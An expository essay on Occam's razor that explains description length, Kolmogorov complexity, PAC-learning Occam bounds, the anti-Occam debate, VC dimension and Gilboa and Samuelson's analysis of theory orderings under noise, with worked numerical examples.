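# Occam's razor and the choice between deterministic and probabilistic world models

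## Simplicity, fit and precision: the basic notions

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, the simpler of two theories is better. Scientists appeal to it, statisticians build versions of it into their methods, and philosophers still argue about what justifies it. The principle is harder to apply when the theories differ in how much they predict. For example, one theory may predict every observation exactly but take many pages to write down, while another takes only a line but leaves part of what happens to chance.

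Suppose a string of 1,000 bits alternates 0101... except at 50 scattered places where the bit is wrong. We could describe it with three models. The first is an exact list of all 1,000 bits. The second is "alternates, with 5% errors", in which each bit follows the alternating pattern with probability 0.95. The third is "fair coin", which gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every place. The list gets every bit right. The coin model is about as short as a model can be, but it misses the obvious pattern. Most people would pick "alternates, with 5% errors", although it is neither the shortest of the three nor the most accurate, so they must be trading brevity against accuracy.

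### World models and Bayes' rule

A world model is a rule that takes a history of observations and gives either what comes next or how probable each continuation is. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate the idea with a coin and a deck of cards. For a fair coin, heads has probability 0.5 whatever came before. For a deck in a known order, the cards already turned over determine the next one, which has probability 1, while every other card has probability 0. The model of the deck is deterministic because it puts all the probability on a single continuation, and the model of the coin is probabilistic because it spreads probability over several. Determinism is the extreme case, and the same formulas cover both kinds of model.

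Of the three models of the string, only the exact list is deterministic. It stops at bit 1,000, so it can't predict bit 1,001 without an added rule. Noise is the part of the data that a model leaves to chance, whatever its real cause. Under "alternates, with 5% errors", the 50 exceptions are noise even if a loose wire or an undiscovered rule produced them.

The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the data actually observed. Suppose the first four bits are 0101, with no exception among them. The exact list gives them probability 1, "alternates, with 5% errors" gives them 0.95 multiplied by itself four times, which is about 0.81, and the fair coin gives them 1/16. To get from likelihoods to a verdict on the models one also needs a prior, the weight that each hypothesis has before the data come in. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a hypothesis H and data x,

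P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / Σ P(x | Hᵢ) · P(Hᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. The left-hand side is the posterior, the weight of H after the data. If each of the three models starts at one third, the four bits move the list to about 53%, the alternating model to 43% and the coin to 3%.

A list copied from the data has a likelihood of exactly 1 at every length, and no likelihood can exceed 1. With equal priors, Bayes' rule will therefore favour the copy over any probabilistic model, and more data will only increase its advantage. Only the prior can prevent this. The equal starting weights used here were not legitimate, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 bits and the priors must add up to 1, so nearly all of these lists must start with a weight very close to zero. Coding theory offers a systematic way to determine how close.

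### Probabilities as code lengths

A code assigns a string of bits, called a code word, to each possible message. In a prefix-free code, no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one ends. For example, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) assign the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 to the symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4. The message 1421 becomes 0111100, which can be decoded in only one way.

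Short code words are scarce. Whoever uses 0 as a complete word can have no other word that starts with 0, and has thereby spent half of all the possibilities. A word of two bits uses up a quarter of them, and in general a word of length l uses up 2⁻ˡ. The Kraft inequality puts this budget into a formula: a prefix-free code with word lengths l₁, l₂, ... exists exactly when

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + ... ≤ 1.

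In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no room remains for a fifth word.

Those four fractions can be treated as probabilities. The code above is the right one for a source that emits symbol 1 half of the time, symbol 2 a quarter of the time, and symbols 3 and 4 an eighth of the time each. Conversely, an event of probability p gets a code word of −log₂ p bits: one bit for p = 1/2, three bits for p = 1/8, ten bits for p = 1/1024. If −log₂ p is not a whole number, we round it up, which adds less than one bit and hardly matters when a long message is coded as a single block. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that no prefix-free code has an average length below Σ p · log₂(1/p), which he called the entropy of the source, so no other such code can beat this one on average by more than the fraction of a bit added by rounding.

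The fit of a model measures, in bits, how well it agrees with the data. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the model's likelihood, so fewer bits mean a better fit. A deterministic model that predicts all the data correctly has a fit of 0 bits.

What happens when somebody uses the wrong code? Suppose all four symbols in the example are in fact equally probable. The best code then spends 2 bits on each. The code with words of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits spends (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits on average, so the mistaken belief about the source costs a quarter of a bit per symbol. This cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per observation that one pays for predicting with a distribution q when the true distribution is p:

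D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log₂( p(x) / q(x) ).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because exchanging p and q usually changes its value. A model is approximately correct if its predictions are on average close to those of the true process by some stated measure, and the divergence is one of the standard measures. It heavily penalizes deterministic models that are even slightly wrong. If a model gives an outcome probability 0, it has no code word for that outcome, and if the true process produces the outcome even one time in a million, the divergence is infinite.

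### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

"Simple" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of thing the theory postulates. The two can conflict. When astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone had seen it, they added an object to their account of the world but kept the laws of celestial mechanics as simple as before. Description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down in a fixed code or programming language, is a measure of elegance.

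One can choose a language in which a favourite theory is short. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, working independently in the 1960s, found a way to limit how much this choice matters. They used universal machines, which are computers that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and halt. (Grünwald and Vitányi use the version in which the programs form a prefix-free set, so that the Kraft inequality applies.) Switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x and is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines, although critics object that this constant may be large.

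The first million binary digits of π look patternless, yet their complexity is tiny. A short program can compute π to any number of digits, and stating the number "one million" in a prefix-free way takes only about 30 further bits. Such strings are rare because there are too few short programs to describe most long strings. Grünwald and Vitányi show that at most a fraction 2^(m−n) of the strings of length n have a complexity of m bits or less. So of all strings of 1,000 bits, no more than one in 1,024 has a description that saves ten bits or more. A sequence of fair coin flips therefore almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. No program can compute the complexity K(x) for every string x. One can keep looking for shorter programs, but there is no general method for establishing that the shortest has been found.

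Models also have a Kolmogorov complexity. For a probabilistic model, it is the length of the shortest program that calculates the model's probabilities, which can be very different from the complexity of what the model describes. For example, typical strings of fair coin tosses have no short description, but the program for the fair-coin model is very short because it only has to return 1/2 for each bit.

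Code lengths also solve the problem of the prior, at least formally. If every model H has a prefix-free description of L(H) bits, the Kraft inequality guarantees that the weights 2^(−L(H)) add up to no more than 1, so they can serve as priors. Long lists then start with very low weights and short rules with higher ones. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule, one finds that the model with the highest posterior is the one with the smallest value of

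L(H) + ( −log₂ P(x | H) ),

that is, description length plus fit. The sum is the length of a two-part code, a description of the data that first states a model and then states the data with the model's help.

### Precision is not fit

Precision is how narrowly a model's predictions confine the possible observations, whether or not the predictions come true. A fourth model of the string, "strictly alternates, without errors", is short and as precise as a model can be, but it is wrong at 50 places. Its likelihood drops to 0 at the first of them, so unless its prior probability was 1, its posterior probability is 0, even though it predicts the other 950 bits correctly. The fair coin, at the opposite extreme, gives every string of 1,000 bits the same tiny probability, so no string can rule it out, and for the same reason it doesn't help in guessing the next bit.

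Weather forecasters and statisticians call this the contrast between sharpness and calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, quoted in Pal's *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009), define sharpness as the concentration of the predicted distribution, which depends on the forecast alone. They define calibration as the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, so it depends on both. If rain forecasts are calibrated, about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain turn out wet. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a calibrated forecast may be uninformative and that a sharp forecast without calibration should not be trusted. The fair coin model is well calibrated on the alternating string, in the crude sense that about half of the bits are ones, but it misses the alternation.

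Forecasters therefore look for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes the usual tool for comparing candidates, a "proper scoring rule" that combines sharpness and calibration in one number. Fit in bits is such a rule. A vague model receives a moderate penalty on every observation because it spreads its probability over many outcomes, while a precise model receives almost no penalty when it is right and a large one when it is wrong.

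### Three readings of the razor

Occam's razor is older than its name. Aristotle held that nature does nothing in vain, and many medieval philosophers followed him, including William of Ockham, who wrote in the fourteenth century that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, traces the rule from there to Isaac Newton, who defended his own version by arguing that God had made the laws of nature. Ockham never spoke of a razor, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*. William Hamilton used the phrase in the nineteenth century, and a later critic, Thorburn, complained that Hamilton had turned "a sound rule of Methodology into a Metaphysical dogma". Philosophy Now's *Parsimony* calls this complaint a bit unfair. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher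 prior probabilities, and in 1973 Hirotugu Akaike published a formula that estimates a model's predictive accuracy from its fit and its number of adjustable parameters.

Thorburn's complaint points to an ambiguity that persists. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) distinguishes an ontological, a methodological and a pragmatic case for simplicity.

On the ontological reading, simpler theories are more likely to be true. This follows partly from probability theory alone, since "A exists" is at least as probable as "A and B both exist", which includes it. But that only justifies leaving B out of a theory. It does not make "A exists and B does not" more probable than "A and B both exist", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A better argument starts from likelihoods. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it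 assigns less to the one that occurs, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. Suppose a string of bits alternates perfectly. One model gives equal probability to the two alternating strings, 0101... and 1010..., and another gives equal probability to the 16 strings that repeat a four-bit block. Both fit the data, but the narrow model gives them probability 1/2 and the flexible one 1/16, so from equal priors the narrow model ends up eight times as probable. Had the string run 00110011..., the narrow model would have been ruled out. The argument favors models whose precise predictions come true, but it gives no reason to expect in advance that the truth is simple. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for that further belief, however one defines simplicity.

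The methodological reading avoids the belief and recommends simple models because preferring them helps people learn, even when the truth is complicated. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, who regards preferring simple models on small samples as a strategy, which "cannot be true or false, it is 'clever' or 'stupid.'" The relevant property is learnability, which means that some method reaches good predictions from a bounded or finite amount of data. Sterkenburg's earlier paper with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), treats learnability as a property of whole classes of hypotheses, not of single ones.

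The pragmatic reading is the least demanding. Simple theories are convenient because they are easier to remember, calculate with and teach, and the physicist Ernst Mach saw science itself as a way of compressing experience. Nobody disputes the convenience, but Sober remarks that finding a theory easy or beautiful does not show why its simplicity should bear on its truth.

Someone who chooses the model "alternates, with 5% errors" for the 1,000 bits may believe that the source really does alternate with random errors, may expect the model to predict the next 1,000 bits well, or may simply want a short description. If somebody later discovers an exact rule behind the 50 exceptions, the belief about the source was false, but betting on the model may still have been the best policy for a person who had only those 1,000 bits.

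## Why short descriptions can be learned from less data

A huge number of rules fit any given 1,000 bits, and most of them will fail on the next 1,000. Learning theory offers a reason to trust a short rule that fits, without assuming that the source is simple. There are few short rules, so it is very unlikely that a bad one will fit a large sample by luck, whereas there are so many long rules that some bad ones almost certainly will.

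In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) turned this idea into a theorem. They used the PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had proposed three years earlier.

### The Occam bound, step by step

A learner receives m examples, each an instance with a label of 0 or 1. The instance might be a position in a very long string, and the label the bit at that position. The instances come independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A hypothesis is a deterministic rule that gives every instance a label, and its error is the probability that it mislabels a new instance from the same distribution. The learner wants an error of at most ε (the "approximately" in PAC) and accepts a probability δ of a larger error (the "probably").

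A given bad hypothesis, meaning one whose error is greater than ε, labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.05 and 100 examples, that bound is about 0.6%.

This calculation is enough if the learner chose the hypothesis before seeing any data, but learners look at the data first and then pick a hypothesis that fits. Among 1,000 bad hypotheses, each with an error just above 5%, about six will get all 100 examples right by luck, and nothing in the sample distinguishes them from a good one. The learner therefore needs a limit on the probability that at least one bad hypothesis fits the data. The union bound provides this limit, since the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities.

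That sum has to stay small even when the list of hypotheses is infinite, which is where code lengths come in. Write every hypothesis in a fixed prefix-free code, and allot to each hypothesis of k bits a share δ · 2^(−k) of the total permitted risk. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. A bad hypothesis of k bits stays within its share if

(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ · 2^(−k).

Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), it is enough that e^(−εm) ≤ δ · 2^(−k). Taking natural logarithms gives

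m ≥ (1/ε) · (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis of k bits or fewer that fits them all has an error of at most ε. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a hypothesis of 100 bits needs 20 · (69.3 + 4.6), or about 1,480 examples, and a hypothesis of 1,000 bits needs about 14,000. The number of examples depends much less on δ. Cutting δ from 1% to one in a million adds only 184.

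One can also fix the sample size and solve for the maximum error. Given 1,480 examples and the same δ, a hypothesis that fits them all has an error of at most 0.8% if it is 10 bits long and at most 5% if it is 100 bits long. At 1,000 bits the limit is 47%, hardly better than guessing. A rule that stores the labels takes about one bit per example, so k grows as fast as m and the limit never falls below 69%, however much data there is. The exact list of 1,000 bits is a rule of this kind, so its perfect fit is no evidence about any other bits.

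The bound gives a sufficient amount of data, which may be far more than necessary. For a patternless string of a million bits, the only exact rule is a table of about a million bits, and the bound for 5% error is about 14 million examples. If every position is equally likely to come up, a learner who memorizes the bits it has seen and guesses the rest reaches 5% error after about 2.3 million. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every distribution of instances.

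Finding the shortest hypothesis that fits is often impractical. For some kinds of rule the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Blumer and colleagues showed that a nearly shortest hypothesis is enough. An Occam algorithm, as they called it, runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sample's size. If the true rule has ℓ bits, the algorithm returns a hypothesis that fits all m examples and has at most ℓ^c · m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1.

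The condition on α means that the hypothesis's length must grow more slowly than the sample size, so a large enough sample always satisfies the bound. But allowing a hypothesis longer than the shortest one can greatly increase the amount of data needed. With ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = 1/2, the learner needs about 1.9 million examples, compared with 1,480 for the shortest hypothesis.

### When no hypothesis is exact

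Sakakibara points out in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that these results depend strongly on noise-free examples. In a long string that alternates except for errors at 5% of positions, the rule "strictly alternates" would mislabel about 74 of 1,480 randomly chosen positions. A learner who insists on a perfect fit has to reject this rule, even though no other short rule fits nearly as well.

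To keep such rules in play, the learner has to compare error rates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, covers a hypothesis fixed in advance: the probability that its true error exceeds its error rate on the sample by ε or more is at most e^(−2ε²m). Allotting the same shares of risk as before gives

m ≥ (1/(2ε²)) · (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

The factor 1/ε has become 1/(2ε²), which raises it from 20 to 200 when ε = 0.05. The 100-bit hypothesis now requires about 14,800 examples. With that many, the learner can be 99% confident of drawing a sample on which no rule of 100 bits or fewer appears more than five percentage points more accurate than it is.

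The tenfold difference comes from how the learner rules out hypotheses. When an exact rule is available, one mistake is enough to discard a hypothesis, and a rule with 5% error makes a mistake about once in 20 examples. When every rule makes mistakes, the learner has to count them, and the counts fluctuate. Suppose one rule has an error of 20% and another 25%. In 100 examples they make 20 and 25 mistakes on average, but either count could easily be off by four, so the worse rule will often look better. Four times as many examples only halve the fluctuation in the observed rates, so the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, the 100-bit rule needs about 7,400 examples if it fits exactly and 370,000 if it doesn't.

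Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible fluctuations in a rule's observed error rate, which occur when the rule is wrong half of the time. The error rate of a nearly exact rule fluctuates less, so the data it needs falls back towards the smaller amount given by the formula for exact rules. Sterkenburg mentions a line of research on such "fast rates", which hold under further assumptions about the distribution. If the two formulas are taken at face value, an approximate rule of 100 bits needs about as much data as an exact rule of 1,000 bits, at a tolerance of 5%. Giving up exactness would then save data only if it made the rule at least ten times shorter.

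### Herrmann's anti-Occam algorithm

Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the chapter *Occam's Razor* of their textbook on learning theory, call the result "a formal justification of the Occam principle, albeit in a restricted setting". The philosopher Daniel Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, accepts the theorem but rejects this interpretation, because he denies that the guarantee comes from the hypotheses being simple. In the derivation above, brevity matters only because it limits the number of hypotheses. Herrmann defines an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers the same number of hypotheses but takes the most complex ones, and he proves that it needs no more data. Interpreted the same way, his theorem would justify preferring complex hypotheses.

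Judea Pearl made this point before the theorem, in a similar analysis published in 1978. Sterkenburg quotes his remark that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". Pearl would have reached the same results with any other set containing the same number of hypotheses.

In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose serial number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the number of examples. With 200 examples, that leaves 46 rules. A rule with 5% error gets all 200 examples right with probability 0.0035%, so the probability that any bad rule among the 46 fits is below 0.2%. Yet most of these rules are extremely long. The number of digits in the largest serial number is itself a 458-digit number.

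Shalizi's rules are not complex in Kolmogorov's sense, since "the rule with number p^(p^p) for p = 199" is a short description. But Shalizi adds that an equally sparse random set of rules would do as well, and the typical members of a random set have no short description in any ordinary language. They do have short names in a code made for that set, because six bits are enough to pick one of 46. The Occam bound holds for every prefix-free code, as long as the learner chooses the code before seeing the data. The learner can therefore get a tighter bound by committing to a short list of rules in advance, whether or not those rules are simple.

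A short list of rules is of little use if they are all bad, so Herrmann asks what guarantees that the restricted set still contains an approximately correct hypothesis. He answers that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that each hypothesis space has a "similarity property", so that some hypothesis in the restricted set resembles the true one closely enough. He thinks the argument depends mostly on this assumption.

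Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) dispute this premise in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. An Occam algorithm may return hypotheses of up to ℓ^c · m^α bits, where ℓ is the length of the true rule. This limit is never less than ℓ, so the true rule is always among the candidates, and no similarity is needed. A learner who searches some other small set can't be sure it contains the true rule without already knowing something about that rule. Shalizi's learner, for example, succeeds only if a good rule happens to have one of those 46 serial numbers.

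They also deny that Herrmann's algorithm is well defined. Description lengths have a lower limit of zero but no upper limit, because any rule can be written in a longer way. There need not, therefore, be any "most complex" hypotheses to choose. Even if we count only each rule's shortest description, a search that starts from the complex end must include nearly every rule before it is sure to include the true one. There are 2^(2^n) ways to label all strings of n bits. By the formula for exact rules, with the same ε and δ, a search through nearly all of them needs about 14,300 examples for n = 10 and 14.5 million for n = 20.

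Shalizi has since added a comment on the exchange. He sympathizes with much of the reply but thinks that anti-Occam algorithms are well defined and merely depend on how one writes the hypotheses down, as Occam algorithms also do. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this and answer that learnability depends on it too. In one of their examples, finding a logical formula of a certain form that fits the data is as hard as a map-colouring problem known to be very difficult, but the task becomes manageable if the learner may write the answer in another form.

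The two sides are closer on the main question than the titles suggest. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that the flaws in the anti-Occam algorithm are not fatal to Herrmann's general argument, and they agree that the theorem gives no reason to think a simple hypothesis more credible. They defend ordering hypotheses by length as practical, because it has a natural starting point and a learner who knows nothing about the true rule can raise the permitted length until some hypothesis fits. They allow that other orderings with a starting point could serve the same purpose. Herrmann is right that the guarantee comes from having few hypotheses, though his critics are also right that a small set may not include the true one. Neither point favours brevity in one particular language over every other ordering that eventually reaches all the hypotheses.

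Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse to the theorem in 1990. They showed that a PAC-learnable class of rules has an Occam algorithm if the class is closed under exception lists, meaning that a rule in the class with a finite list of corrections attached is still in the class. Roughly, one runs any successful learning method and appends the examples its answer gets wrong as exceptions. The result fits the data perfectly and is still shorter than the data, because the exceptions are few. In their version, the permitted length of the hypothesis depended on δ. Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). Herrmann had said that such a converse would be more noteworthy than the original theorem. However, the converse shows only that compression is possible where such learning is possible, and a learner may do just as well with a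 method that compresses nothing.

### Classes of hypotheses and the VC dimension

If the number of hypotheses matters and the nature of each one does not, it makes sense to stop asking how simple a single hypothesis is, as Sterkenburg does in a 2025 paper in *Minds and Machines*. He agrees with Herrmann about single hypotheses, whose description lengths depend on the language used to describe them, but argues that learning theory supports a preference for simple classes of hypotheses.

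Counting hypotheses is too crude for this purpose. Infinitely many straight lines divide a plane into a 0 side and a 1 side, and most have no finite description because their coordinates never end, yet people learn such dividing lines from modest samples. Sterkenburg instead uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of hypotheses shatters a set of instances if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest.

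The class of rules "label everything above t as 1", with one rule for each number t, has VC dimension 1, because its rules can give a single point either label but can't label the lower of two points 1 and the upper one 0. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3. A class of 2^k hypotheses has VC dimension at most k, since labelling d points in every possible way takes 2^d different hypotheses. A class with few adjustable parameters can still have a high VC dimension. Sterkenburg's example is the class of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

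A class that can match every labelling of the data learns nothing from matching the actual one, so a low VC dimension makes a good fit informative. In a theorem of 1989 that Keinath-Esmail and Louis reproduce, Blumer and his co-authors gave a sample size for hypotheses that fit every example, in which the VC dimension takes the place of the number of bits. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 it comes to about 1,300 examples for the threshold rules and 3,900 for straight lines. Without an exact hypothesis the required number grows in proportion to

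(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

with the same square as in Hoeffding's inequality. If the dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every distribution. Sterkenburg regards the VC dimension as a plausible measure of simplicity, since it doesn't depend on how anyone writes the hypotheses down, though he grants that there are others.

The guarantee is only that the learner will probably find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best one in the chosen class, and even the best one may be poor. If no straight line gets below 30% error, more data will only bring the learner closer to 30%. Sterkenburg quotes Pedro Domingos, a critic of the razor, who complained that the theory gives no guidance on choosing the class. Sterkenburg accepts this as unavoidable. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that every learning method fails in some situations where another would succeed. They also imply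 that a preference for simplicity, averaged over all possible true rules, does no better than random guessing.

He therefore treats simplicity as a means to learnability. Anyone who wants a guarantee of learnability has to state their assumptions as a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. They therefore have reason to make the class as simple as their prior knowledge permits. Without the limit set by prior knowledge, this advice would be absurd, because the simplest class contains a single hypothesis, has dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn.

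Prior knowledge is often too weak to single out a small class. Sterkenburg deals with this in a follow-up paper through a method of Vapnik's called structural risk minimization. The learner lines up a sequence of classes, such as dividing curves of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the nth class a weight w(n), with weights that add up to at most 1. The method then selects the hypothesis with the smallest sum of observed error and a penalty proportional to

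√( (VC dimension of the nth class − log w(n) − log δ) / m ).

The term −log w(n) is a code length for the class. Like the k bits in the Occam bound, it appears because each class gets a share of the allowed probability that the bound fails. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples m grows, so a complicated class whose penalty is too large at 100 examples may have an acceptable one at 100,000.

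One can reject the whole framework. It assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, which successive observations of one world rarely are, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that the effect of dropping this assumption is often hard to assess. The probability 1 − δ also describes the method before the data arrive, though readers easily mistake it for the probability that the selected hypothesis is good. Shalizi objects that Occam's razor is supposed to lead to the truth, whereas a learner can sometimes predict better with a model known to be false. Sterkenburg acknowledges such complaints as limits on the scope of learning theory, and he promises accurate prediction to those who accept that goal.

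None of this shows that the world is simple. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite experiments in which deep neural networks learned simple logical functions well but did poorly on complex ones, which are the vast majority. If such networks succeed in practice, the data that people care about must be unusually simple, and learning theory does not explain why. The Occam bound would still hold in a world where every true rule took a billion bits to write down and no short rule came close. A learner in that world who tried all the rules of up to 100 bits on 1,480 examples would have a 99% chance of finding none that fitted.

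## Which ordering of theories, and how much misfit to tolerate

Most people who have to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 say 16, because each number is twice the one before and the nth is 2^(n−1). But the formula

−(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8

also gives 1, 2, 4, 8 for the first four places, and its fifth value is 7. The four numbers can't decide between the two formulas, so anyone who prefers doubling must have a reason that does not come from the data.

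The example comes from *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, by the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), which examines whether a learner could manage without such reasons. The paper calls a ranking of theories objective if it depends only on the probabilities that the theories give to the observed data, and subjective if it doesn't depend on the data at all. Ranking by likelihood is objective in this sense, while a preference for short formulas or a prior is subjective.

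The Occam bound assumes that examples come independently from a fixed distribution. Gilboa and Samuelson drop this assumption and study a single history that follows a pattern fixed at the beginning. They compare this problem to finding out whether the globe is warming, as opposed to forecasting the weather on a given day.

### When one theory is exactly right

In each period an agent predicts the next bit, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Only the long-run average score counts. The agent's theories are world models, and at first all of them are deterministic. They can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, they include the true theory, and every finite string of bits fits at least one of them. The computer programs that always produce an answer form such a collection.

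If the agent ranks theories by likelihood alone, it can only separate refuted theories from unrefuted ones, because a deterministic theory has likelihood 1 until its first mistake and 0 afterwards. The unrefuted theories always include some that predict 0 next and some that predict 1, since either continuation fits some theory. Gilboa and Samuelson assume that an agent with no other criterion is equally likely to pick a theory of either kind. It is then right with probability 1/2 in every period, and its long-run score is 1/2.

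The assumption looks odd after a thousand 0s in a row, when anybody would expect another 0. Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) reply in *Preferring Simplicity*, an earlier version of the paper, that whatever makes people expect another 0 is already a preference among theories, and so belongs in the ranking. They also say that an uneven choice would do better on some patterns only by doing worse on others.

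Now let the agent break ties with an order of theories that it fixed in advance. For each theory, only finitely many others may rank ahead of it or level with it. Ranking by description length meets this condition, since there are only finitely many descriptions of any given length. In each period the agent uses the highest-ranked theory that the data have not refuted.

Suppose the true theory is number 5,000 in the order. Each of the 4,999 theories ahead of it either always predicts correctly or makes a false prediction at some point and drops out for good. Since there are finitely many of them, all those that ever go wrong are gone after a finite time. From then on the agent predicts every bit correctly, so its long-run score is 1.

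A finite number of mistakes doesn't affect a long-run average, but here that number can be enormous. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least the theory that made it, so the agent makes at most 4,999 mistakes in the example. But if the agent orders theories by length, a true rule of 20 bits may have about a million others ahead of it, and a rule of 100 bits about 10³⁰. The Occam bound gives an amount of data that is enough, while Gilboa and Samuelson's theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually succeed.

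Orders that violate the condition can fail in two ways. Suppose an order ties all theories that begin with a 0 for first place. If the first bit is a 0, the agent never has to leave this infinite group and has no guidance within it. Another order compares two theories at the first place where they differ and prefers the one that predicts a 1. This order has no ties, but if the data consist entirely of 0s, the true theory ranks behind every other. The agent then predicts a 1 in every period and scores 0, which is worse than guessing.

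Gilboa and Samuelson show that keeping each theory until it fails does not remove the need for an ordering. In their example the data are again all 0s, and the agent picks only theories that predict exactly one 1 at some later date. It keeps each theory until the predicted 1 fails to appear, then picks another of the same kind. With the selection probabilities they choose, its score is 1/2. The agent reaches a score of 1 if every theory has a fixed positive probability of selection, because it then eventually picks the true theory and keeps it. But fixed probabilities are themselves a preference among theories that does not come from the data.

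### When the true theory makes mistakes

So far the order has had no downside, because it only chose among theories that fitted perfectly. In the second half of their paper, Gilboa and Samuelson add an error rate e, below 1/2. Each theory, like the true process, now assigns probability 1 − e to one of the two bits in every period. For example, "Alternates, with 5% errors" has e = 0.05. Nobody can score more than 1 − e in the long run, since even an agent who knows the true theory will be wrong whenever an error occurs.

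An agent who demands the best possible fit will eventually reject the true theory. At some point the true theory will favour the wrong bit, while some other theory, such as "alternates, except at places 17, 58 and 83", would have favoured every correct bit so far. The agent switches to that theory, and when it too gets a bit wrong, the agent switches again.

Gilboa and Samuelson conclude that such an agent scores 1/2 even if it breaks ties with a good order. This requires the extra assumption that, once the true theory has been ruled out, the top-ranked theories that remain include some that predict 0 next and some that predict 1. They admit that this is not obvious. It seems doubtful when theories are ranked by length, because the shortest theory that perfectly fits a noisy alternating string may well be "alternates" plus a list of exceptions, which would go on predicting most bits correctly.

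The natural remedy is for the agent to tolerate some misfit by setting a threshold γ and treating all theories that have been right in at least a fraction γ of the periods as fitting equally well. The true theory will eventually stay above the threshold if γ is below 1 − e, but will sooner or later fall below it if γ is above 1 − e. The agent also needs an ordering of theories, because so many pass that it would otherwise have to guess among them. It can then use the highest-ranked theory that passes.

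Even this can go badly wrong. Suppose the true process favours 1 in every period, with 10% errors, and the threshold is 80%. The agent ranks ten theories above all others, and what each one favours depends on which of the ten currently have a record of at least 80%. The highest-ranked theory with such a record favours 0, and the other nine favour 1. (If none has such a record, all ten favour 1.) So at least nine of the ten favour 1 in every period, and a 1 occurs 90% of the time, which gives the ten an average record of at least 81% in the long run. At least one of them must therefore be above the threshold. The agent uses the highest-ranked theory that is, which is the one that favours 0, so the agent is right only 10% of the time. The theories earn their good records in periods when the agent is using a different one. Gilboa and Samuelson construct such theories for every error rate e and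 every threshold below 1 − e, and the agent's score always falls to e.

To prevent this, the agent considers how steady each theory's record has been. It ignores the first k periods, in which luck plays a large part. For each theory, it then counts the later periods at which the theory's record up to that point was at least γ. It uses the theory with the highest count and breaks ties by the order of the theories.

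If k is large, the true theory will very probably stay above the threshold from period k onwards, so any theory that dips below it even once permanently ranks below the truth. Only finitely many theories rank ahead of the truth, and the number of those that have never dipped can only shrink, so the agent eventually settles on one theory. Because the agent uses that theory in every later period, its record and the theory's become the same, and that record is at least γ. As γ approaches 1 − e from below and k grows, the agent's score approaches 1 − e, the best possible. The agent still needs an ordering of theories as well as a test for a steady record, because some theory always fits the entire history perfectly and would therefore have had a perfect record at every earlier date.

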